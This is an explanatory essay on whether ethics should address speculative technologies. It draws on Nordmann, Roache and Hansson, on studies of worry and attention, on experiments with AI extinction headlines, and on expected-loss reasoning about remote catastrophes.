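Nordmann and Rip said that most nanoethics was too futuristic, but they supported this with examples rather than a count. The review of the field that they cited suggests otherwise for its early years. The reviewers sorted publications on nanotechnology and society into governance, perception, science and philosophy, and found that most concerned governance and perception. Researchers at the University of Bergen put a long bibliography of this literature, up to September 2006, on UiB's *ELSA Research* page. It includes work on the health effects of nanoparticles, public attitudes, risk management, federal spending on environmental research and preventive arms control, as well as an essay that connects nanotechnology with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The article that followed *If and Then* in the same issue of NanoEthics was about nanoparticle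 toxicity and informed consent.

This does not quite refute Nordmann and Rip. A paper on governance can be about governing nanofactories, so sorting papers by subject doesn't measure how speculative they are. The bibliography also covers all kinds of social research, while Nordmann and Rip were complaining about ethics, and it ends before much of the growth that worried them. They may have been right about philosophers in 2009, but to show it, someone would have had to check whether each paper discussed a technology that existed.

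Lee Vinsel, who writes about technology and its critics, made a similar complaint about researchers in a 2024 essay. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's summary of the essay, *Start Where the Pain Is*, many progressive academics publicly condemn technology's harms but then study the latest hyped technology, which few people use and which cannot yet have caused those harms. If Vinsel is right, the choice of research topic is one place where displacement does occur, since a scholar can write only so many books.

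### Do people run out of worry?

Psychologists have tested a related idea, the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains that the main rival hypothesis is affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat makes people more worried about others.

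The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test this, because it suddenly gave almost everybody a large new worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found that they were about as concerned about climate change as before. Answers to three of the four questions about its seriousness did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. But the researchers also examined about 124 million British tweets, and found that the share mentioning "climate" had fallen by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent.

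Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Elke Weber, the psychologist who had proposed the finite pool of worry, co-wrote the paper.

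Other results are less clear. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of Twitter in which climate tweets contained less fear and anger as Covid cases and deaths rose, which its authors took as support for Weber's hypothesis. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed, and cites research in which worry about the climate decreased during armed conflicts. In experiments that CU Boulder (2020) reported, people who focused on an environmental risk, even momentarily, found it more frightening and more worthy of action, which suggests that a threat nobody discusses for years may come to seem less serious.

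This evidence supports Nordmann more than it might seem to, because ethical work consists mostly of attention, and attention, rather than worry, appears to be limited. An ethicist can worry about nanoparticles and immortality at once, but cannot write about both in the same hour. But Covid was a present emergency that drew attention away from climate change, a slower and partly future problem, whereas Nordmann feared that future problems would draw attention away from present ones. Covid and climate change are also different subjects, while someone who reads about a remote use of a technology may become curious about its present uses.

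### Headlines about extinction

The closest test of whether discussing a technology's remote risks displaces concern about its present harms involves artificial intelligence. Critics have often said that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from harms it already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June.

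In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, and a control group read nothing. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

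Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms, which suggests that their worry spilled over. The rise in the third experiment was smaller, at 0.12 points, and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple tests.

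One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment had more participants and found a rise of 0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. These two figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42. The drop in the second experiment was probably due to chance, though a small distracting effect remains possible.

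This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms. But people rating dangers on a scale can give every one the top score. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. Nor did they test whether years of such headlines change where research money goes, how legislators spend their time or what young scholars choose to study. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

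Stories about the future may even help people notice more kinds of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) asked people to name possible harms and sorted the answers into 17 types. It measured the spread of the answers with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. H is zero if everybody names the same type. It was 2.329 for people who had no story, 2.927 for people who only had a story, and 3.701 for people who also discussed it interactively. Since 2ᴴ gives the equivalent number of equally common types, these values correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 types.

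The larger gain came with discussion, so much of the benefit may have come from talking rather than from the story. The stories were also about AI in healthcare, which is much less remote than molecular manufacturing. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that thinking about imagined cases must narrow people's view of real ones.

### Money and legislation

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) investigated whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. They divided the argument that it does into four alleged effects: such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to turn legislation towards the future too. For each effect, they asked whether it had occurred, whether talk of extinction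 had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument that discussing extinction from AI distracts from its present harms. They noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cited figures the writer Grunewald collected in 2023, which showed that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that funders were still supporting organisations that worked on present harms. They conceded there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator who cares most about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might think ineffective.

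One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development and so has a stake in the answer. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Every kind of interest in AI grew enormously after ChatGPT's release, so present harms could have received more attention than before but still less than they would have without the talk of extinction. Newsom's veto is also an awkward example, because California's legislators had already spent time passing the bill.

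The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treats the question as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question.

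Campaigners may face a more direct opportunity cost. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction messages do little to distract the public, which mostly ignores them, but an organisation that paid for them could have spent the money on a campaign that worked.

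### Does ethical debate make a promise look real?

The complaint that ethical debate lends credibility to speculative technologies would apply even if ethical attention were not scarce. An ethicist who asks who should have access to a memory pill implies that the pill will work. Nordmann and Rip thought this was why the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were "the first to call for ethical consideration" of its predicted uses. An ethicist's worry about a technology's power seems more credible than a promoter's claim that it is powerful, because the ethicist appears to be independent.

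The best evidence that ethicists do this concerns a drug that already existed, the Alzheimer's treatment donepezil. In 2002 researchers trained 18 pilots on a flight simulator, then gave half of them donepezil for 30 days and the other half a placebo. The pilots on donepezil performed about as well as before, while those on the placebo got slightly worse. The researchers warned against using this result to argue for widespread use in people without dementia.

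In *Generating genius*, Wade, Forlini and Racine (2014) examined how 27 press articles and 22 bioethics articles on cognitive enhancement had used this small experiment. All but one, a bioethics article, presented the drug as beneficial. Only four press articles and one bioethics article mentioned any of the original researchers' caveats. Bioethicists used the language of enhancement in 7 of 14 claims about the result's wider meaning, and journalists in 7 of 23. Both groups gave mostly accurate details about the experiment. They exaggerated mainly by using a modest result about older pilots to support a debate about improving healthy minds. The original researchers had encouraged this by ending their paper with ethical concerns about enhancement.

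This shows that bioethicists can exaggerate a drug's promise as readily as journalists. How common this is remains unclear, because Wade and colleagues included only articles that mentioned the experiment, which excluded any bioethicist who thought it too weak to mention. They also did not measure whether ethicists' writing led anyone to believe in the drug or fund research on it.

Sociologists have studied how expectations affect investment. *Contested futures*, an article on personalised medicine, describes how visions of a technology attract money and support, and how the dominant ones steer investment towards some futures, often at the expense of others. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) emphasises that people are not equally able to create and spread hype, and that charismatic leaders often champion it. Most nanoethicists began writing when the American government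 was already spending heavily on nanotechnology, so they can hardly have caused the original enthusiasm. They may have helped to sustain it, but nobody has measured by how much. Adam Hedgecoe, a sociologist at Cardiff University, complained in *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations* that researchers who studied expectations about genomics had paid little attention to the part bioethics played.

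The alarming headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so warnings can make a technology seem more powerful. This is a harm only if the warnings are exaggerated, because people learn something from accurate ones.

Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, considers it a danger in campaigns against AI systems that supposedly detect emotions from people's faces. A critic who demands that such a system be equally accurate for every race has accepted that it can be accurate for someone. Sharma thinks critics should first ask whether the system can do what its sellers claim.

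European campaigners took this approach, with some effect. For emotion recognition, the first draft of the European Union's AI Act mainly required companies to tell people when they were using it. Campaigners objected that this would legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis, since psychologists had repeatedly rejected the theory that each emotion has a uniform outward expression. The final law banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, with exceptions for criminal investigations. In effect, the campaigners applied Nordmann and Rip's remedy of checking the quality of a promise. They had an advantage over critics of molecular manufacturing, because companies were already selling the systems and psychologists had already tested the theory.

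## Can a remote possibility deserve attention because the stakes are high?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache thought that Nordmann was attacking the wrong thing, and in her 2008 reply in NanoEthics she called speculation a "red herring". In her view, ethicists, scientists and others whose job is to prepare for new technology should focus on maximising whatever is most valuable. Sometimes that will lead them to a present problem and sometimes to a remote one, even when other problems are more likely to arise.

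Roache had two reasons for refusing to exclude overly speculative scenarios from debate. One was that excluding them would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. A research council decides what to fund partly by considering what the research might lead to decades later, and an ethicist who could discuss only existing products would have little to say about that. Nordmann partly answers this objection by asking ethicists to examine the promises that scientists make to funders. But it is hard to examine a promise to end ageing without asking what would happen if scientists kept it.

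Her other reason was that the limit would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She argued that some very unlikely events would be so bad that it is best, on balance, to prepare for them. Her example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that physicists were then building near Geneva. Some people thought there was an extremely slim chance that it would destroy the Earth and had gone to court to stop it.

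Roache made the same point against John Weckert and James Moor, who wanted to apply a precautionary principle only to "credible" threats. Such a principle is a rule for acting against serious threats before the evidence is complete, and people usually prefer it to cost-benefit analysis because it is more cautious. Roache noticed that Weckert and Moor's version is in one way less cautious, because it ignores some unlikely threats that cost-benefit analysis would count if they were severe enough.

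Her reply addresses only Nordmann's complaint that speculation squanders ethical concern. In a footnote she sets aside two others, that if-and-then statements make scenarios seem more probable than they are, and that they raise unintelligible questions about ourselves and our future. She says these do not by themselves make a compelling case, and that the second problem arguably does not exist, though she lacks the space to explain why.

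Setting aside the complaint about probability is a mistake, because Roache's own position depends on probabilities. Someone who wants to do the most good has to consider how likely each outcome is, and a writer who has dropped the "if" will misjudge those likelihoods. Roache knew how easily this happens, and she notes in another footnote that people's estimates of likelihood vary with how desirable, familiar and controllable an outcome seems.

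Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff had made a similar argument in 2007, in the collection on nanoethics that they edited with Moor and Weckert. They compared advanced nanotechnology to a political course with "even a bare possibility" of leading to a war that would kill millions. They wrote that people would be morally obliged to take that possibility seriously, however remote. But the two cases differ in an important way, because a government considering a risky policy can drop it, while in 2007 nobody was in a position to build a nanofactory or decide against building one.

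### A small chance of a large loss

*Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of cold fusion, calls the underlying principle "big bang, low bar". The worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can reasonably ignore it. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom *Gatekeeping* quotes, gives two examples. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, and courts accept that some guilty people will go free in order to avoid convicting the innocent. Both decide how much evidence to demand by considering how bad each kind of mistake would be.

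The usual way to make this precise is expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a remote technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000 units, and a present problem has a 90 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 units. The expected losses are:

- remote technology: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100
- present problem: 0.9 × 100 = 90

The remote technology comes out slightly worse, although it will almost certainly cause no loss at all. So Roache is right that an ethicist cannot dismiss a subject only because it is unlikely. But the result depends heavily on the small probability:

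| Chance of the remote loss | Expected loss | Compared with the present problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 11 times larger |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | slightly larger |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 times smaller |

The two expected losses are equal when the small probability is 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,100. To know which problem is worse in this example, someone would have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 11,100, which nobody can do for a machine that does not exist.

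Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for risk analysts' habit of acting as though they were at a roulette table, where anyone can calculate the odds, when their situation is more like entering an unexplored jungle. Engineers can find out how often an established airbag fails by counting accidents, but they cannot do this for a new design. They can try to work out its probability of failure from those of its parts, but this is less reliable than it looks. If each of two safety valves has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is 1 in 250,000 only if the failures are independent, and they may not be, because a careless maintenance crew may neglect both valves.

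*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which applies the principle to artificial intelligence, replies that people often have to act without good statistics. The engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 had no large trials to rely on. When a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use whatever rough probabilities experts can give them. This is a fair reply for a shuttle launch, because the engineers had inspected seals from earlier flights and NASA had to decide whether to launch. Ethicists who wrote about nanofactories had no comparable evidence and no deadline.

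Experts can also be wrong about their own estimates. Hansson imagines a group who conclude that a new therapeutic microbe has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of mutating into something virulent. The people who receive the report may care less about that number than about whether the experts have made a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) develops this point for risks with low probabilities and high stakes. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the experts' argument is sound, then

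P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument about the microbe is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the microbe turns virulent. The second term is then 1 in 1,000,000, which makes the overall risk about a hundred times the experts' figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong.

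This seems to help Roache, since a very small estimate has much more room to rise than to fall, but it does so only when the doubtful argument is an argument for safety. In the cases that annoyed Nordmann, the doubtful argument was usually the one for expecting the technology to arrive. If that argument is flawed, the technology becomes less likely, and so do its dangers.

Very large stakes bring another difficulty, known as Pascal's mugging, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses. In one version, an unarmed stranger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little the victim believes the stranger, the stranger can promise more. Anyone who argues from expected loss can raise the stakes in the same way. If critics persuade an advocate that a disaster has only a 1 in 1 billion chance, the advocate can restore an expected loss of 100 units by claiming that the disaster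 would cause a loss of 100 billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts that this worry is reasonable and says that any practical answer will have to rely on expertise.

### What an hour of work would prevent

An ethicist deciding what to work on needs to know how much loss the next hour of work would prevent. Even a reliable estimate of the expected loss would not be enough, because a terrible problem may be one that nobody can do anything about yet.

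Suppose that 100 hours of work on the present problem would reduce its probability from 90 to 80 per cent, preventing an expected loss of 10 units. Suppose also that 100 hours of work on the remote technology would reduce its 1 in 10,000 chance by a hundredth, preventing an expected loss of 1 unit. Work on the present problem is then ten times as good a use of the time, although the problem's total expected loss is smaller. But if so many people already work on it that another 100 hours would reduce the probability only from 90 to 89.9 per cent, work on the remote technology is ten times as good a use of the time.

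Roache's standard requires this comparison, since nobody can maximise what is valuable without asking what their work will achieve. Nordmann's complaint about opportunity cost requires it too. They disagree much less about principle than their language suggests. Roache shows that the comparison could favour a remote subject, and Nordmann thinks that it rarely did in nanoethics.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says that anticipatory ethics is especially appropriate when technology is advancing rapidly, discoveries may reach the public soon afterwards, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence which ones occur. He thinks AI meets the last condition because designers can build safeguards into the systems. By contrast, he says, ethicists have only a nominal ability to shape nanotechnology or human cloning. Someone could therefore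 accept Lazar's case for anticipatory ethics and still agree with Nordmann about much of nanoethics.

Lazar also gives an example of early work that he thinks succeeded. Researchers showed that machine-learning systems would discriminate against minorities if organisations used them carelessly, and then proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems. He argues that this is why the harm has so far been smaller than their writings might have led people to fear. This is plausible, though slow adoption could also have limited the harm. It is hard to show that prevention worked, just as it is hard to judge the genome project's ethics programme, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

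Some people would reject expected loss as the measure. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people will die. The expected number of deaths is one in each case, but he thinks there can be moral reasons to regard one as more serious. Supporters of precaution often give priority to large, improbable accidents. If they are right, remote catastrophes deserve more attention than their expected loss alone would justify, but it still matters whether the attention would prevent anything.

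### Too many possibilities

In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson quotes both Roache's passage about the collider and Lin and Allhoff's passage about war, and classes them as mere possibility arguments. He gives the negative version this form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So A should not happen.

The positive version replaces "should not" with "should" in both places. In the negative version, A might be developing nanotechnology and B might be a new way to control minds. In the positive version, B might be a device that clears blocked arteries.

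The label fits Lin and Allhoff better than Roache. They thought people should consider the war "no matter how remote" it was, so they relied on the possibility alone. Roache relied on weighing costs and benefits, taking probability into account. But she did not say how probable she thought the collider disaster was, and a lawsuit shows only that somebody feared it.

Hansson thinks that mere possibility arguments can be good. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger as a joke. Somebody tells him to stop because it might be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should obviously put it down. The argument works because he would lose only a joke by listening, pulling the trigger has no comparable chance of doing him good, and everyone knows that a loaded pistol could kill him.

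Few decisions about technology are like this. Hansson considers somebody who wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices might prove poisonous after years of use. But the devices might also cure people whom doctors cannot cure at present. Stopping the research could therefore harm patients, as continuing it could, so the mere possibility of harm is not enough to decide whether the research should stop.

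There is also no end to such arguments. Almost any action could start a social conflict that grows into a war. Hansson's example is a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark, which might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might a decision not to build it. People discuss only a small selection of the possibilities that somebody could invent, and Hansson warns that the selection will be biased if one side of a dispute has more money or passion than the other.

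A precaution can also outlast the reason for it. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. At a conference in February 1975 they agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the work resumed with safeguards. Hansson complains that 44 years later much of the ethical literature still described genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects. His other example is the permanent ban on blood donation by men who had sex with men, which many countries introduced in the early 1980s to keep HIV out of transfusions. Laboratories later developed tests that made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but many countries kept it, which made donors scarcer and may have encouraged prejudice. Anyone who follows Roache's advice to prepare for unlikely harms should also consider the harm a precaution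 can do when it is kept too long.

### Polywater and the collider

Hansson thinks science can often dispose of a mere possibility. His favourite example is polywater, a supposed new form of water that Soviet scientists reported in the 1960s. According to Time's *Unnatural Water*, researchers made it by letting water vapour collect in very thin glass tubes in a vacuum, and all the polywater in Russia, the United States and Britain would have filled little more than a thimble. People suggested using it as a lubricant or antifreeze. According to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, the journal Science published spectroscopic measurements on 27 June 1969 that seemed to provide the missing proof that polywater was real.

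The physicist Frank Donahoe warned in Nature that polywater might grow by converting ordinary water until it had replaced all the water on Earth and killed everything. Soon afterwards, other scientists showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson points out that if everyone had heeded Donahoe's warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and people might still believe in polywater.

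Polywater is a good example, but it is easier to be confident about it now than in the summer of 1969, when a respectable scientist could believe that it existed. If it had been as dangerous as Donahoe feared, repeating the experiments would have been reckless. There was already a better reason for calm, which was that water had been in contact with sand and rock for billions of years without the oceans turning into anything else.

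Physicists used the same kind of reasoning about particle accelerators. Some had feared that collisions at new energies might create a form of matter that would absorb every atom of the Earth. Physicists dismissed the fear because particles from outer space constantly hit the planet with the same or higher energies, and the planet is still here. This is much stronger evidence than the collider's having since run without disaster, which everybody would expect if the chance of disaster was very small.

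Not everyone thought such arguments were secure enough. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* tested whether the published reassurances about an earlier American collider were as strong as they seemed, without arguing that the risk was too large. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, and the fear was that a dangerous one might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The paper observes that in everyday research scientists often dismiss a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe.

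These cases partly support Roache, because somebody had to take the collider disaster seriously enough to check it. But the first stage required little ethics, since physicists could find out whether the disaster was possible without anyone developing a theory of justice for a world that had lost its water. Nordmann praised the public response to global warming for checking the "if" in the same way.

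Molecular manufacturing is harder to check, because there is no equivalent of cosmic rays. Researchers tested another of Hansson's examples, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, by comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people, and found no difference in rates of autism. There was also no plausible mechanism. Without one, Hansson says, one might as well suspect skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream. A technology that nobody has built has no users to compare, so we can only ask whether there is a plausible mechanism.

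### Which possibilities to take seriously

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson offered two tests for possibilities that science cannot yet settle. One, the test of alternative effects, is to check whether the same technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect of equal importance. Insect-sized flying robots, for example, might make it easier to attack another country, but they might also help governments watch each other's armies, which could prevent wars. A critic might reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender might answer that governments could use them to find terrorists. Hansson does not settle this dispute, but he thinks the test is useful because it makes people examine what their first argument assumed.

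A possible effect fails the test of alternative causes if it could happen just as easily without the technology. One example is the feared "nano divide" between those who have nanotechnology and those who do not. The world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine, and any useful new technology might create another, including whatever governments would fund instead. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology. Until somebody can outline how it would work, the possibility supports research in general, not nanotechnology in particular.

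These tests don't use numerical probabilities, but they still require comparing plausibility. Hansson says that two possibilities also balance when nobody can tell which is more plausible. He adds that a tie cancels the original argument but does not justify the opposite conclusion. This is sensible, but someone who knows very little will find many ties.

In 2011 Hansson put the tests into a procedure with five steps:

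1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute them or make them more specific.
3. Apply the two tests to those that remain.
4. Judge how serious each one is, by asking whether it involves something new, whether its effects would be unlimited in space or time, and whether it would disturb a complex system such as an ecosystem.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from several possible futures, and look for a choice that would be defensible in all of them.

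Hansson illustrates the fourth step with a new species of earthworm that aerates soil better than the common one and would eventually replace it. Even if biologists had answered every specific worry, refusing to release the new worm would not be irrational. Unlike a second bridge to Denmark, the worm is new, has effects that nobody could confine, and would alter ecosystems that people might be unable to restore.

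The fifth step, which Hansson (2007) describes in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, is to evaluate a decision as if one of its possible futures had come about. The fear that self-replicating nanomachines will one day replace humanity looks serious at the fourth step, because the machines would be new, could spread anywhere and might wreck ecosystems. Looking back from a future in which nobody ever managed to build them, a small feasibility study would be easy to defend, but a ban on all nanotechnology would not, since it would have deprived people of useful materials and medicines. In a future where the machines did get loose, the study would look inadequate but much better than nothing. The procedure therefore favours modest, reversible precautions. It does not determine how much money a study should receive, or which of two serious possibilities should come first.

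*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes the opposite approach to probability. It argues that ordinary risk analysis has nothing to start from with the most advanced AI, because nobody can list the events that might occur. It recommends systematically inventing plausible catastrophes and estimating the probability and cost of each, then repeating the process. This at least prevents a writer from presenting a frightening story without estimating how likely it is. But Hansson's warning about the tuxedo fallacy applies, because a number attached to an invented story can look like a measurement.

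### Who has to produce the evidence?

Lin and Allhoff's second argument concerns what to assume when nobody knows whether a technology is possible. They pointed out that people once thought gas streetlights, telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers were impossible or impractical, and suggested that it is perhaps prudent to treat most such possibilities as "reasonable until proven otherwise". But their list contains only inventions that worked. A full list would include perpetual-motion machines and polywater, and nobody knows what share of the technologies once called impossible eventually worked.

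Nordmann thinks this kind of reasoning puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Someone who wants the public to act on global warming has to produce evidence that the threat is real. Nordmann accuses Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord of excusing advocates of cognitive enhancement from producing such evidence, and of requiring people who refuse to prepare for it to justify themselves.

In 2006, Bostrom and Ord published the reversal test, which is meant to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Suppose somebody thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would also be bad to lower it. If the answer is yes, the person apparently believes that intelligence is at or near the best possible level, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The person then has to justify this position, perhaps by arguing that evolution has already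 found the best balance or that the change would be too risky. If no explanation works, Bostrom and Ord suspect bias.

They added a double reversal test for people who are still unconvinced. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everybody's intelligence, and doctors can cancel the effect with a permanent genetic therapy. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and because the therapy is permanent, everybody will become cleverer than they were before the chemical arrived. If people would not want doctors to undo the therapy, it is hard to see why they should oppose the same increase in intelligence without the chemical.

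Nordmann objects that the first test offers a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement. His objection is not quite fair, because the test lets people give other reasons, even though Bostrom and Ord reject the ones they consider. Nordmann concedes that the objection does not apply straightforwardly to the double test, but he says the double test shows more clearly what is wrong with their approach. In his view, it treats a human being as a set of separate quantities that people can optimise one at a time.

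He also misplaces the burden of proof that the test creates. Bostrom and Ord ask whether higher intelligence would be good if people could have it. Anyone who says it would be bad can reasonably be expected to defend that claim, but the reversal test does not address the separate claim that no one knows how to produce it. A person could pass the test, welcome enhancement in principle, and still refuse to spend any time preparing for it. The test would foreshorten the conditional only if someone used it to show that enhancement was on its way.

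Nordmann then compares this reversal of the burden of proof with creationism. Creationists sometimes say that because biologists cannot prove evolution with absolute certainty, schools should treat creation as one more unproven theory. Nordmann finds "just such an inference from lack of certainty to equiprobability" in Bostrom's essay on accelerating change for the 2006 Demos anthology.

In the quoted passage, Bostrom says that assuming artificial intelligence is impossible, or thousands of years away, is "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. Any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI therefore rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concludes that it is important to consider the possibility that people will build intelligent machines within 50 years.

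Bostrom does not say here that the two outcomes are equally probable. Calling two assumptions unwarranted means that neither has enough support to be taken for granted. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to AI being impossible or thousands of years away, a 20 per cent chance to human-level AI by 2050, and a 70 per cent chance to some date in between. This person can agree with everything Bostrom says in the passage and still think that human-level AI will probably not exist by 2050.

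In his next sentence, Nordmann summarizes Bostrom differently, taking him to mean that if we cannot be sure something is impossible, that is sufficient reason to take it seriously. This is an argument from mere possibility, and it does not require equal probabilities. The summary is closer to Bostrom's text but still inaccurate, because "could well" means more than "might conceivably". Bostrom was claiming that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI by 2050.

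The passage's main weakness is that it gives no evidence for this chance. Bostrom begins by rejecting the extreme view that AI is impossible or will take thousands of years, but a reader can agree with him and still have no reason to think it might arrive in the next 50. Nordmann could have asked why anyone should prefer 50 years to 200, and nothing in the passage answers that question. AI has since advanced so far that the possibility no longer looks remote, but this progress does not supply the reasons that were missing in 2006.

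The comparison with creationism is also unfair because biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution, so creationists are asking people to ignore what they know. In 2006 nobody had comparable evidence that human-level AI would not exist by 2050. People who planned for a 2050 without it were making a forecast too, and Bostrom was entitled to ask them for reasons. The burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim, and it grows with what they want others to do about it, so asking readers to consider a possibility requires less evidence than asking a government to rewrite its laws.

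Philosophers are still arguing about the step that Bostrom left out. Richard Yetter Chappell has claimed that "just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if we should be 99 per cent confident in a model on which they are low. He makes an exception when an equally credible possibility has opposite stakes and cancels the first, much as in Hansson's test of alternative effects. David Thorstad objects in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, because he thinks people who argue this way assign a substantial probability without producing substantial new evidence for it. Chappell's arithmetic is correct. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000,000 units gives an expected loss of 10,000, far above the expected loss of 90 from the present problem. But if the evidence supports only a one in a million chance, the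 expected loss is one unit.

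## What can imaginary technologies teach?

Disputes about probability matter only when somebody claims that a technology might arrive. Philosophers often imagine machines without claiming that they might exist, and Nordmann does not object to this. Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceives us about everything we perceive. A modern version replaces the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat and feeds it false experiences. Nordmann says that philosophers take such stories seriously enough to learn from them, but not "seriously enough to believe them".

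Nordmann thinks that enhancement technologies can serve the same purpose. He suggests asking people whether they would choose roughly the bodies and minds they have if they could choose any. A story about immortality or thought-controlled machines makes the question more vivid. The discussion may raise a question psychologists can study, such as how long people feel better after cosmetic surgery, or lead to a debate about what people want from technology. He objects to such a story only when somebody presents it as foresight.

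Nordmann understood Roache to count thought experiments as a kind of speculative ethics, which would make his criticism apply to much of ordinary philosophy. He answered in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (2014) that people who conduct a thought experiment keep in mind that its premise is contrary to fact, whereas he was criticizing people who ask "what if" in order to prepare for the consequences. He added that we can judge an imagined society as a proposal, by asking whether it would be good for people like us, without calling it a possible future.

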